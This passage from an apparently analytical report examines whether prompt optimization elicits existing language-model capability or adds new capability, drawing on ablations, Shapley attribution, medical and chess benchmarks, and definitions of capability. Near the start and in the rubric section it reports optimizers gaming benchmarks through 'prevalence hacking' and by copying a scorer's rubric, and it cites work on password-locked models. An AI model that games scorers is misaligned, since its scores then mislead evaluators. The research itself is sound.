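Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the rule exploits how often each answer is correct in the benchmark. The rule would presumably lower the score on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was the usual answer. It may also have made Claude keep working on puzzles it could solve, and that part of the gain would come from capability Claude already had. Separate scores for puzzles with definite and indefinite answers would help to show how much the rule reduced accuracy on the indefinite ones.

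Melcer and colleagues also tested whether optimizers need correct labels, by running the searches with deliberately wrong answers in the training data for a set of difficult science questions, a set of arithmetic problems and Web of Lies. If optimized prompts worked by passing on facts from the answer key, false answers should have made them much less accurate. The wrong answers caused no significant loss on any of the three. Melcer and colleagues suggest that the optimizers mostly improved format and general behaviour, such as reasoning before answering. This supports the view that the prompts elicited capability the model already had, although the experiment used one model and could reliably detect only large differences.

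### Why the shares depend on the order

Removing a section and testing it alone can give different answers about how much it contributes. Suppose a prompt adds two things to a baseline, a cue to reason and some demonstrations, with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 60 |
| Reasoning cue only | 70 |
| Demonstrations only | 66 |
| Both parts | 80 |

If the experimenter adds the cue first, it contributes 10 points and the demonstrations contribute 10. If the experimenter adds the demonstrations first, they contribute 6 points and the cue contributes 14. The final prompt and the total gain of 20 points are the same in both cases.

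Removing the cue from the finished prompt lowers the score by 14 points, and removing the demonstrations lowers it by 10. These losses add up to 24 points, more than the whole gain of 20. When each part is tested alone, the cue adds 10 points and the demonstrations add 6, for a total of 16. The other 4 points of the gain come from using the two parts together.

One solution is to average over the possible orders. The cue then gets (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 points, and the demonstrations get (6 + 10) / 2 = 8, which adds up to 20. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) applies it to prompts. For n parts, the share of part i is

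φ_i = (1 / n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. B is the set of parts that come before part i in a given order, and v is the score of the prompt with those parts.

The averages require a score for every combination of parts. That means four scores for two parts, but 256 for the eight sections of the Web of Lies prompt. Melcer and colleagues tested 16 partial versions, and Medprompt's ablation tested the parts in only one order. Each score also varies by chance, so small shares mean little without many test questions.

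Averaging also hides the effect of combining parts. In the invented example, the two parts together add 4 points that neither produced alone, and averaging credits 2 to each. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) shows the same problem with a real chain-of-thought demonstration, where Shapley values gave the first two sentences nearly equal importance because they split joint effects evenly. That even split is a convention. If the cue favours the elicitation reading and the demonstrations favour the engineering reading, the 4 points can't be credited to either reading, and reporting all four scores is more informative.

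Another approach is to compare many prompt revisions and see which kinds of edit tend to go with higher scores. Gong and Wen (2026) did this in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, using 2,095 revisions from DSPy and adjusting for differences between the prompts before each edit. On maths problems, the change in accuracy was about 10 points lower for revisions that added general directives such as "make sure to" than for other revisions, though most of that difference came from one dataset. On multi-step tasks, the change was about 6 points higher for revisions that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning.

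These are associations, as Gong and Wen acknowledge. Optimizers often change several things in one revision, so an edit that looks harmful may only have been made alongside the real cause. Their measures also sometimes disagree. On the sequential tasks, more irrelevant material, as rated by GPT-4o, was associated with lower scores, but a higher word count was associated with higher scores, even though they treat the two measures as roughly equivalent. The work is a useful source of hypotheses, but dividing one prompt's gain among its parts still requires an ablation.

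### Rules copied from the scorer

*Compile as Hypothesis* includes such an ablation for a prompt that had come to include the scorer's criteria. GEPA wrote the prompt for gpt-6 on a financial-analysis task. A program scored each answer against a fixed rubric, and GEPA's meta-model received the failed answers' results on each part of the rubric. The resulting prompt had a section of style rules that required a summary in one of the rubric's templates, specified how to name the financial metrics and warned that violations would score zero.

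| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | .7039 |
| Optimized | .8441 |
| Optimized, without the style rules | .8092 |

The total gain is .140, and removing the style rules reduces it by a quarter (.035), to .105. The paper attributes the .035 to gaming the rubric and the .105 to better instructions, such as a clearer order of calculations and clearer accounting terms.

The paper's more detailed scores make this division less certain. Removing the style rules left the format score at a perfect 1.0 but lowered accuracy from .687 to .617. The total scores are close to an equal average of format and accuracy, so the fall in accuracy accounts for the whole .035 drop in the total. If "accuracy" includes whether the summary matches the template, the rules were a way to game the rubric. If it measures only the financial content, the rules somehow helped gpt-6 with the analysis, and it is unfair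 to call them gaming.

The remaining .105 also doesn't necessarily show capability that gpt-6 already had. An instruction about the order of calculations might elicit standard practice that the model had already learned, or it might supply a convention specific to this benchmark. Even legitimate instructions could contain information that the model lacked.

The experiment also lacks one of the four scores needed to average over orders, the score for the baseline prompt with only the style rules added. The rules added .035 after everything else was in place. If they had no effect when added alone to the baseline, their average share would be about .017. If they alone raised the baseline score by .10, their share would be about .067.

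These figures are uncertain. The paper's main text gives the optimized score as .8914, while the ablation and the appendix give .8441. Only .8441 fits the reported gain of .14, since .8914 would make the gain nearly .19. The paper's standard test set for these tasks has only 20 examples, and on a test set of that size, the fall in accuracy amounts to about 1.4 examples. Repeated runs of the same baseline differed by up to .007 on the same day and .028 between days. The style rules probably helped on these questions, but their share of the gain could be noticeably different on another 20.

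### Requirements the score ignores

An optimizer can also raise a score by ignoring instructions that the scorer doesn't check. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, set out their hypotheses and tests before running the main experiment. They used GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad (the best-known method based on written criticism) to rewrite prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt asked for an answer of at most 20 words with citations, or the word "UNANSWERABLE" if the documents weren't sufficient. It also required the model to respond with only a single JSON object, a standard machine-readable format.

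The optimizers received only the exact-match score, the share of answerable questions on which the model's answer matched the key. That score rose by 21 to 34 points. Invalid or missing citations also rose, by 11 to 42 points, which is serious damage by the study's preregistered measure.

Han and Kim then looked for the cause in an analysis they had not planned. The optimized prompts led Claude to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. Responses were limited to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and many reached the limit before the answer began. The study counted a response with no readable answer as failing every content requirement, and 98% of the new citation failures came from such responses. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else, every response had a readable answer and citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt.

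| HotpotQA, % | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| No readable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit | 2.7 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 25.7 |

The output limit therefore strongly affected how much each prompt appeared to help. MIPROv2's prompts gained 21 points with the short limit and 45 with the long one, moving from last place to first. Anyone dividing up those gains would have to count the limit as one of the parts, even though it isn't in the prompt.

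With the optimized prompts, Claude still broke the instruction to output only JSON. But 90.4% of its responses to the starting prompt also failed the strict format check, mostly because it put code markers around the object. Software can easily strip those off, but reasoning before the object is harder to handle, and a strict program would reject the response. Across HotpotQA and a second question-answering benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, the optimizers kept the key phrase of a requirement in 61 of 63 cases. Reading the prompts alone would therefore have given the wrong idea of how Claude responded to them.

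Reasoning plausibly accounts for much of the HotpotQA gain, but Han and Kim did not test it separately. Exact match also rose on SQuAD 2.0, where the model finds the answer in a short passage, from 35% to between 72% and 78%. Finding a phrase in a passage seldom takes much reasoning, so some of that gain may have come from matching the answer key's wording.

A further experiment suggests that some of the HotpotQA gain depended on breaking the format. Han and Kim repeated the searches, but gave a score of zero to any response that violated a requirement. With the 1,024-token limit, the share of responses with reasoning before the JSON fell from 38.9% to 25.7% under GEPA's new prompts, and exact match fell from 62.2% to 54.9%. TextGrad's prompts showed the same pattern, with exact match falling from 54.9% to 42.8%. The new prompts differed in other ways too, so these drops are only a rough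 estimate of how much the extra reasoning helped.

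## Which shortfalls prompts repair, and why gains shrink on stronger models

Whether a new prompt can raise a low score depends on why the score was low. *Compile as Hypothesis* divides headroom, the room a score has to improve, into three kinds. Protocol headroom comes from format errors and misread instructions, physical headroom from limits on how much a model can read or write, and knowledge headroom from facts or abilities missing from the weights. The paper tested models that reason before answering by default, so it has no category for reasoning that a model could do but doesn't. Many older models have this shortfall, so this report counts it as a fourth cause.

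| Cause of the low score | What should raise the score | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task or format | A line about format, a demonstration or a more tolerant extractor | Count the answers the scorer can't read |
| Unused reasoning | A cue to reason | See whether the model already writes out steps |
| Missing knowledge | The missing facts, or a different model | Supply the facts and see whether the score rises |
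| Too little output space | A higher limit, or a prompt that leads to shorter answers | Count the responses that reach the limit |

The last cause is the easiest to demonstrate. When *Compile as Hypothesis* limited responses to 150 tokens, the score fell to .15, and none of the six methods of writing or optimizing the prompt raised it. A prompt that led the model to give shorter answers might have helped, but none of the six methods produced one.

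### Format and reasoning on the same maths problems

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of format and reasoning on GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark. It used three older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a generalist; Mathstral-7B, which is tuned for step-by-step maths; and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generalist that does well on reasoning benchmarks.

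They scored the same written solutions with two extractors. One searched for the marker that precedes the final number in GSM8K's own solutions, and the other prompted the model to state its final answer as a single number. Qwen's scores were as follows.

| Demonstrations | Looking for the marker | Asking for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

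Qwen had solved most of the problems from the start, but with one demonstration the first extractor couldn't read 96.5% of its answers. The middle column alone would therefore give the false impression that Qwen had learned maths from the demonstrations. Adding an instruction about the format raised the score with the first extractor from 3.0 to 83.3. With the second extractor, the same instruction lowered the score from 86.9 to 83.4, so it fixed the scoring but slightly hurt the maths. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that small changes in prompting and evaluation can produce very different results from the same model.

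The effect of a cue to reason depended on the model.

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best score with GSM8K demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

The cue added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 for each of the other models. Llama sometimes gave its answer before reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues chose a problem about mixing two fruit drinks to show the difference. Llama answered 16 litres, worked out the correct figure of 15, and then went back to 16. Mathstral wrote out the steps without being told to and got 15.

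Llama also had more room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. The cue removed 43% of Llama's errors, compared with 20% of Qwen's and 14% of Mathstral's. Without the cue, Mathstral and Qwen were already doing most of what it is meant to elicit.

The demonstrations lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem, and Mathstral did score 83.6% with demonstrations it had written itself. They warn that developers still often use demonstrations from the dataset when they report a new model's baseline. Such a baseline can understate the model's ability and make any later prompting method look better than it is.

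### Medical exams after o1-preview

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Nori and colleagues compared it with earlier models that November in their follow-up to Medprompt.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | GPT-4o, plain prompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| MedMCQA | 79.1 | 76.4 | 83.9 |
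| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| Clinical knowledge (MMLU) | 95.8 | 89.1 | 93.6 |

With a plain prompt, o1-preview made 59% fewer errors on MedQA than GPT-4 Turbo did with Medprompt, but it did worse on clinical knowledge.

Nori and colleagues then tried Medprompt's components separately on o1-preview, running each test three times. Adding five demonstrations clearly lowered the model's MedQA score and did slightly more harm than good across all the benchmarks. A fuller description of the task helped a little. Taking a majority vote over runs with shuffled answer options helped on every benchmark.

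These results fit the four causes well. Chain-of-thought prompting was Medprompt's most valuable component, and o1-preview reasons without being prompted to. Voting still helps because o1-preview's answers vary from run to run.

Prompts could still change how much o1-preview reasoned. One prompt told it that the user was in an emergency and needed the quickest possible answer, and another told it to take as much time as it needed. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of reasoning tokens.

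The extra computation therefore remained. Nori and colleagues estimate that answering all 1,273 MedQA questions using GPT-4o with demonstrations cost about $5 and reached 88% accuracy. GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and reached 92%, and a vote over five runs of o1-preview cost about $500 and reached 96%. A plain prompt makes o1-preview reason at length, which it did not do with GPT-4, so the two baselines involve different amounts of computation.

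MedQA now has little room to show a prompting gain. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0%, which leaves at most four points to gain, and Google researchers have found wrong labels, missing information and ambiguity in some of the questions. Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview had already reached the highest score the answer key allows.

Newer studies add harder questions. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, rate MedQA as intermediate and MedXpertQA, an expert-level set with ten options per question, as difficult. They tested open models with different limits on output length. If a model reached the limit without answering, they made it answer immediately, so a low score under a tight limit reflects reasoning cut short rather than a missing answer.

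Models without reasoning training typically used 500 to 1,000 tokens whatever the limit, even when prompted to think step by step, and their accuracy soon levelled off. Most reasoning models gained little from a higher limit on PubMedQA, the easiest set, but several gained more on the difficult sets, where they used more of the available tokens. A higher token limit therefore matters mainly when the questions are hard and the model has learned to use the extra tokens.

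Pushing a model to keep reasoning can also make its answers worse. Oh and colleagues added the word "wait" after each response from two medical reasoning models with 7 billion parameters to make them revise it. On PubMedQA, both became less accurate with more revisions. One became more likely to produce the right answer at some point, but then abandoned it.

On the question sets in this study, medical models usually outscored general-purpose ones, but not the recent Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. On a benchmark of clinical calculations, the medical models usually did worse. Prompting is therefore only one reason general-purpose models can match medical ones, because newer general-purpose models are also better to begin with.

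### Null results on hard science questions

If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, telling it that it is a world-class expert shouldn't help, because the instruction adds no knowledge. Wharton Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested this with six models and 12 prompts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the expert personas gave no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy.

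An average can stay the same while results on individual questions change. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 3* that performance on some questions varied dramatically between prompts, but that there was no reliable way to predict which prompt would help which question. If a model usually answers a question correctly under one prompt, it can in some sense answer it. But choosing the best prompt for each question after seeing the scores would use the answer key, so the resulting total would overstate what anyone could get from the model in practice.

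*Compile as Hypothesis* tested automatic optimizers, including GEPA, on the same kind of question, apparently using qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model from Alibaba. On 190 GPQA Diamond problems, five of the methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, below the plain prompt, which scored 87.3% and 88.6% in two runs. GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt.

This is a small preprint, and its null results don't prove that prompting has no effect. If two prompts gave different results on 19 of the 190 problems, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.3 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of three or four. A four-point gain would remove nearly a third of the errors, since only about 13% of the answers are wrong.

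The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, is weaker still. The paper selected 90 problems on which the model scored about 10% with a plain prompt and seemed to have room to improve. It then compared six methods on 30 of them, and each got two or three right. A prompt that doubled the model's true accuracy to 20% would raise the average from three right to six, and a difference that small often arises by chance.

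In a second round of 100 problems, the results with GEPA's prompt and the plain one did not differ significantly (p = .219). An exact test gives that p-value if, for example, only one of the two prompts leads to a correct answer on six problems, and it is the same prompt on five of them. Either prompt could therefore have scored four points higher than the other.

The paper concludes that the model lacked the necessary knowledge and that users in this position should change the model instead of the prompt. That is plausible. GEPA added some rules from the training problems to its prompts, including conventions for writing molecules as text, but these didn't help on the test. A rule that solves one chemistry problem often doesn't apply to another.

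But the paper didn't test the diagnosis directly. The model may have known the relevant facts but failed at the reasoning. A direct test would have supplied the facts, as Richter and colleagues did for incomplete maths problems.

The service behind a model can also change a score more than any prompt does. In one session, the plain GPQA prompt scored 65.0%, though the same prompt had scored at least 87.3% 48 hours earlier. The paper attributes the drop to a temporary change by the provider and excludes that session. Anyone who ran the baseline that day and the optimized prompt on another would have reported a gain of over 20 points.

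Prompt engineering sometimes fails to improve weaker models too. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 74.5% with a plain prompt, between 74.0% and 74.3% with optimized instructions, and 78.3% when the prompt included five similar solved examples.

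On elementary maths, the plain prompt scored only 54.5%, which left plenty of room to improve. But that prompt told the model to output only the letter of the answer, and the optimizer had instructions to preserve the output format. If the model scored low because it didn't reason before answering, the optimizer was not allowed to fix that.

### Gains on chess puzzles

The chess experiments by Lesort and colleagues show more clearly how gains vary with model strength, because they cover eight models. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. The scores below are averaged over three runs on the 559 test puzzles, and the second column shows how much each model wrote per move under the plain prompt.

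| Model | Tokens per move | Plain prompt | Best optimizer | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.84 | 5.90 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | None | 7.27 | 9.30 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.47 | 10.44 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.63 | 12.28 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.49 | 16.28 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.30 | 33.87 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.72 | 31.48 | No |
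| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.90 | 32.74 | No |

(Jev picks from the list of legal moves and writes no text. For Luna, the table shows the best of the prompts that differed from the original.)

The gains don't shrink steadily as the models get stronger. The weakest model gained almost nothing, and the third strongest gained the most. The two models that reasoned at length had no significant gain, which fits the results for o1-preview. An optimizer that only adds demonstrations lowered their scores, to 23.2% for Luna and 28.9% for Muse Spark.

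Short answers didn't guarantee a gain, since Haiku and GPT-4o Mini also wrote about a dozen tokens per move. The output format for every text-writing model was a move without reasoning, and the optimizers didn't change it, so the gains on the other short-answer models probably didn't come from longer written reasoning.

Flash Lite's gain of 7.57 points is about 42 more puzzles, too many to attribute to luck. The best gains on Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek are only ten or eleven puzzles each. Lesort and colleagues made about 43 comparisons and didn't adjust their significance tests for that number. Fourteen comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Most of the 14 are probably real, but DeepSeek's result rests on only one of them.

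Even for Flash Lite, the best prompt closed only about a quarter of the gap to the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 55.4% with the plain prompt. Most of the improvement came on puzzles rated below 2200. On longer and harder puzzles, the models often found more of the individual moves but seldom the whole solution.

Lesort and colleagues also had Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen play against the chess engine Stockfish from ten starting positions, playing at most ten moves per game. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. Flash Lite's average loss was 56.0 with the plain prompt and 52.7 with the optimized one, and this difference was well within the variation between runs. The other two models showed no significant improvement either.

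This test could hardly have detected one for DeepSeek or Qwen. Missing or allowing a checkmate carries an enormous penalty, so a few such moves pushed their average losses into the thousands and outweighed the rest. DeepSeek's median loss fell from 47 to 33 and Qwen's from 71 to 48, and Stockfish checkmated them less often. Flash Lite's average is less distorted, and its median stayed at 8. Its prompts seem to have made it better at finding a winning tactic when one exists, which isn't the main task in an ordinary opening position.

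### What a later model's score says about an earlier one

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) argued that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. It also reported that chain of thought worked only in large models, so at that time stronger models gained more from the prompt. The gains shrank once developers trained models to reason without being asked, so the size of the gain seems to depend more on the kind of training than on strength alone.

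Nori and colleagues suggest that training has begun to "internalize" the principles behind prompt engineering. The evidence supports this for reasoning cues, which do little for models that already reason. But older models did not necessarily have the capability all along just because newer ones show it without help.

Smaller gains on newer models don't settle which reading is right, because both readings predict them. On the elicitation reading, GPT-4 could already reason through a medical case but needed a prompt to start, and later training made reasoning the default. On the engineering reading, GPT-4 lacked a good procedure, Medprompt supplied one, and later training built a similar procedure into a new model's weights. In both cases, the new model would do well with a plain prompt and gain little from Medprompt.

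On MedQA, o1-preview with a plain prompt answered about 74 more questions correctly than GPT-4 Turbo did with Medprompt. This gap is more simply explained by o1-preview being a better model, with different weights, than by GPT-4 Turbo having been able to answer those 74 questions too and Medprompt failing to bring the answers out. The later model's score is therefore not evidence of what the earlier one could do.

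Llama-3.1-8B gained 14 points from a cue that contains no mathematics, which is good evidence that it could already do the maths. Qwen's higher score without the cue does not strengthen that evidence, because evidence about an earlier model has to come from that model.

A small gain on a new model is equally weak evidence that no prompt could bring out more capability, because it reflects only the prompts that somebody tried. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, one optimizer found no improvement for gpt-6 on the financial-analysis task, while another, GEPA, gained .14, though perhaps partly by copying the rubric.

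## Definitions of capability that give different verdicts on the same gain

GPT-4 scored 81.7% on MedQA with a plain prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. People can agree on every detail of that experiment and still disagree about whether GPT-4 was already capable of scoring 90%, because they define capability differently.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act through tools, gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. Similarly, a language model that can't answer such a test in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. But one success doesn't prove that a capacity exists either, according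 to the survey.

This distinction explains how a score can understate a model's capability, but it doesn't settle how much a prompt may help before the success no longer counts as the model's own. Definitions of capability differ mainly on that point.

### Four definitions

Each definition below needs a frozen model, a task and a required level of success, such as 90% of the questions on a test.

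1. Some prompt: the model has the capability if at least one prompt exists with which it reaches the required level.
2. Limited prompt: the model has the capability if such a prompt exists within stated limits on its length, its cost and its writer's prior knowledge of the answers.
3. Trying: the model has the capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.
4. Actor: a named actor has the capability if that actor can obtain success from the model within a given budget.

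Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most machine-learning practitioners work with something like the some-prompt definition. Under this definition, a model that fails with one prompt still has the capability if it succeeds with another. But the definition is far too broad, because any model that can copy text will pass any fixed test if the prompt contains the answers. It is also nearly impossible to show that a model lacks a capability in this sense, since nobody can try every prompt.

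The limited-prompt definition rules out the worst of these cases. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use an informal version of it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. They consider a prompt unreasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For translating single French words into English, they would accept an instruction to imitate a professional translator, but not a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary.

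Stated limits replace the word "reasonable" with something a tester can check. The limits are still conventions, since nothing about a model makes a 5,000-word prompt fair and a 6,000-word one unfair. But if two laboratories publish their limits, they can tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the rules.

The actor definition concerns a person or organisation as well as a model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that couldn't create it by itself.

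### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin borrow the trying definition from philosophers' accounts of human ability, which say that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Their version for models requires some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which an output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, and it doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions.

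The proposed behavioural test has two parts. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should become 58 when the tester changes 23 to 24, and stay 57 when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+". A model instructed to always output 57 would also get the original sum right, but its answer wouldn't change with the numbers.

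An evaluation then has four steps.

1. Write many questions for the task, and choose several sets of background conditions.
2. Run the model on every question under each set of conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying.
4. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, demonstrations can get a model to attempt the intended task. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's finding that GPT-3 often continued a French passage when they wanted a translation. Chain of thought usually doesn't change which task the model attempts, but makes it more likely to succeed.

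Discarding the questions a model didn't attempt can make it look more capable than it is. If a model attempts only 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right, its success rate after discarding is 90%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, but they don't specify a threshold.

The step can also discard correct answers. In Ness and colleagues' sickle cell question, added details about the boy's family made the model switch its diagnosis, although his symptoms had not changed. The model's original answer was right, but it therefore fails the test for trying. This seems reasonable, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which details are irrelevant.

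Another approach is to measure each skill a task requires on its own, then check whether the model uses those skills in the full task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, infer a model's capabilities from its results on subtasks. In their illustration, a model takes many measurements to get an accurate estimate when that is the whole task, but doesn't fully use this ability when the estimate is one step in a larger task. A low score on the larger task would then mean that the model only partly used a skill it had already shown.

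### Five gains under the four definitions

The table applies the definitions to five ways of raising a score. The limited-prompt definition needs specific limits to give a definite verdict, so the table assumes a maximum of 5,000 words of prompt and ten model calls per question, and that the prompt writer can't use answers to the test questions. The last case comes from *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o saved a program it had written for one number puzzle and reused it on later ones.

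| Source of the gain | Some prompt | Limited prompt | Trying | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key in the prompt | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the actor has the key |
| Bare cue to reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medprompt, 90% on MedQA | Not shown | No, if preparation counts | Probably | Yes, with solved questions |
| Rules from a stronger meta-model | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, with both models |
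| Stored program | Yes, with Python | Yes, with Python | Yes, with Python | Yes, with Python |

All four definitions give the same unqualified verdict only for a bare cue. For example, OPRO's short line about taking a deep breath raised PaLM 2-L's maths score without containing any mathematics. The definition that limits effort would still need to be applied carefully, because finding this line took far more model calls than using it.

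The answer key passes the some-prompt definition because that definition depends only on the score. It fails the test for trying. If the key lists B for a question and the tester swaps options B and C, a model solving the question will switch to C, while a model copying the key will still answer B. Requiring success on new questions would also exclude the key. The key still passes the actor definition, but that result is uninformative because someone who already has the answers gains nothing from the model. To learn what the model contributes, a tester has to compare what the actor can do with and without it.

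### The verdicts on Medprompt

Under the some-prompt definition, whether GPT-4 already had the capability shown by Medprompt depends on the required score and on what counts as a prompt. GPT-4 scored above 85% on MedQA with one fixed set of five demonstrations, but Medprompt reached 90.2% by using different demonstrations for each question and taking a vote over five runs. Under the strictest reading, which requires one fixed prompt for every question, GPT-4 has the capability at 85%, but nobody has shown that it does at 90%.

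Harding and Sharadin would more readily count the gain as capability the model already had. They define a prompting strategy as any procedure that turns a question into an input, which allows a different prompt for each question. They also count voting over several samples as another background condition. Medprompt's shuffling resembles their test, because it checks whether GPT-4 picks the same answer when the letters change. A model that had memorised the text of the right answers would also pass that check, so the 2024 Japanese exam is better evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was solving the questions.

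The limited-prompt verdict depends on which calls count toward the limit of ten per question. Medprompt makes five calls to answer each test question, which is within the limit. But before answering MedQA's 1,273 test questions, it also attempted each of the 10,178 training questions more than once. Counting even one call per training question brings the total to about 13 per test question. The table's limits bar only answers to the test questions, but a tester who barred all labelled examples would reject Medprompt however few calls it made, because it uses solved training questions.

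An organisation that has a bank of solved questions and can write the software can obtain the 90% score, but a person with only a chat window probably can't. The actor definition allows both results, so there is no need to decide which one describes GPT-4.

### Rules from a stronger model

Suppose a strong model writes half a page on how to find the weekday of any date, including a reference day for each century. Given that page, a smaller model that didn't know the method answers most questions correctly. The page contains no answers to particular questions, so it stays within the limits used in the table. Greenblatt and colleagues would probably reject the page, since it seems to provide the capability.

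The trying definition can support either verdict. The small model's answer changes with the date and not with the wording, so its output seems directed at finding the weekday. But if the tester changed the reference day for the 1800s from Friday to Saturday and all the answers for that century moved one day later, "following the rules on the page" would explain the outputs better than "finding the weekday". A student with a misprinted textbook would make the same mistake, though, and we would normally say she can find weekdays when she has a correct book. Under this definition, the tester has to decide which explanation is best.

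A model must also be able to apply the advice it is given. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that strategies written by large models could in principle help smaller ones, but their experiments gave mixed results, and they conclude that stored advice "cannot fully compensate for inadequate base capability". So when a small model succeeds with the stronger model's rules, its own capability probably accounts for part of the success.

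### A program that GPT-4o wrote and reused

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). There are at most 7,680 expressions to check, counting every order, operation and arrangement of brackets. A computer can do this instantly, though it would be tedious by hand.

Dynamic Cheatsheet gives a frozen model a memory that the model edits as it works through a test. The version that did best on this puzzle has three steps.

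1. Retrieve the three most similar earlier questions, with the answers the model gave to them.
2. Have the model update its notes, keeping whatever seems correct and reusable.
3. Have the model answer the new question with the notes in its prompt. It can also write Python code, which the harness runs.

The model never receives the correct answers, so it has to judge which of its solutions to keep. Early in the sequence of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that searches all the combinations. It saved the program in its notes and used roughly the same code from then on.

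Suzgun and colleagues also ran a version with the same instructions and Python but a memory that always stayed empty. The last column below gives the better result of two versions with memory, so it makes the method look slightly better than it is.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Instructions, no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
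| Balancing equations, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Balancing equations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 100 |
| AIME 2024, GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |

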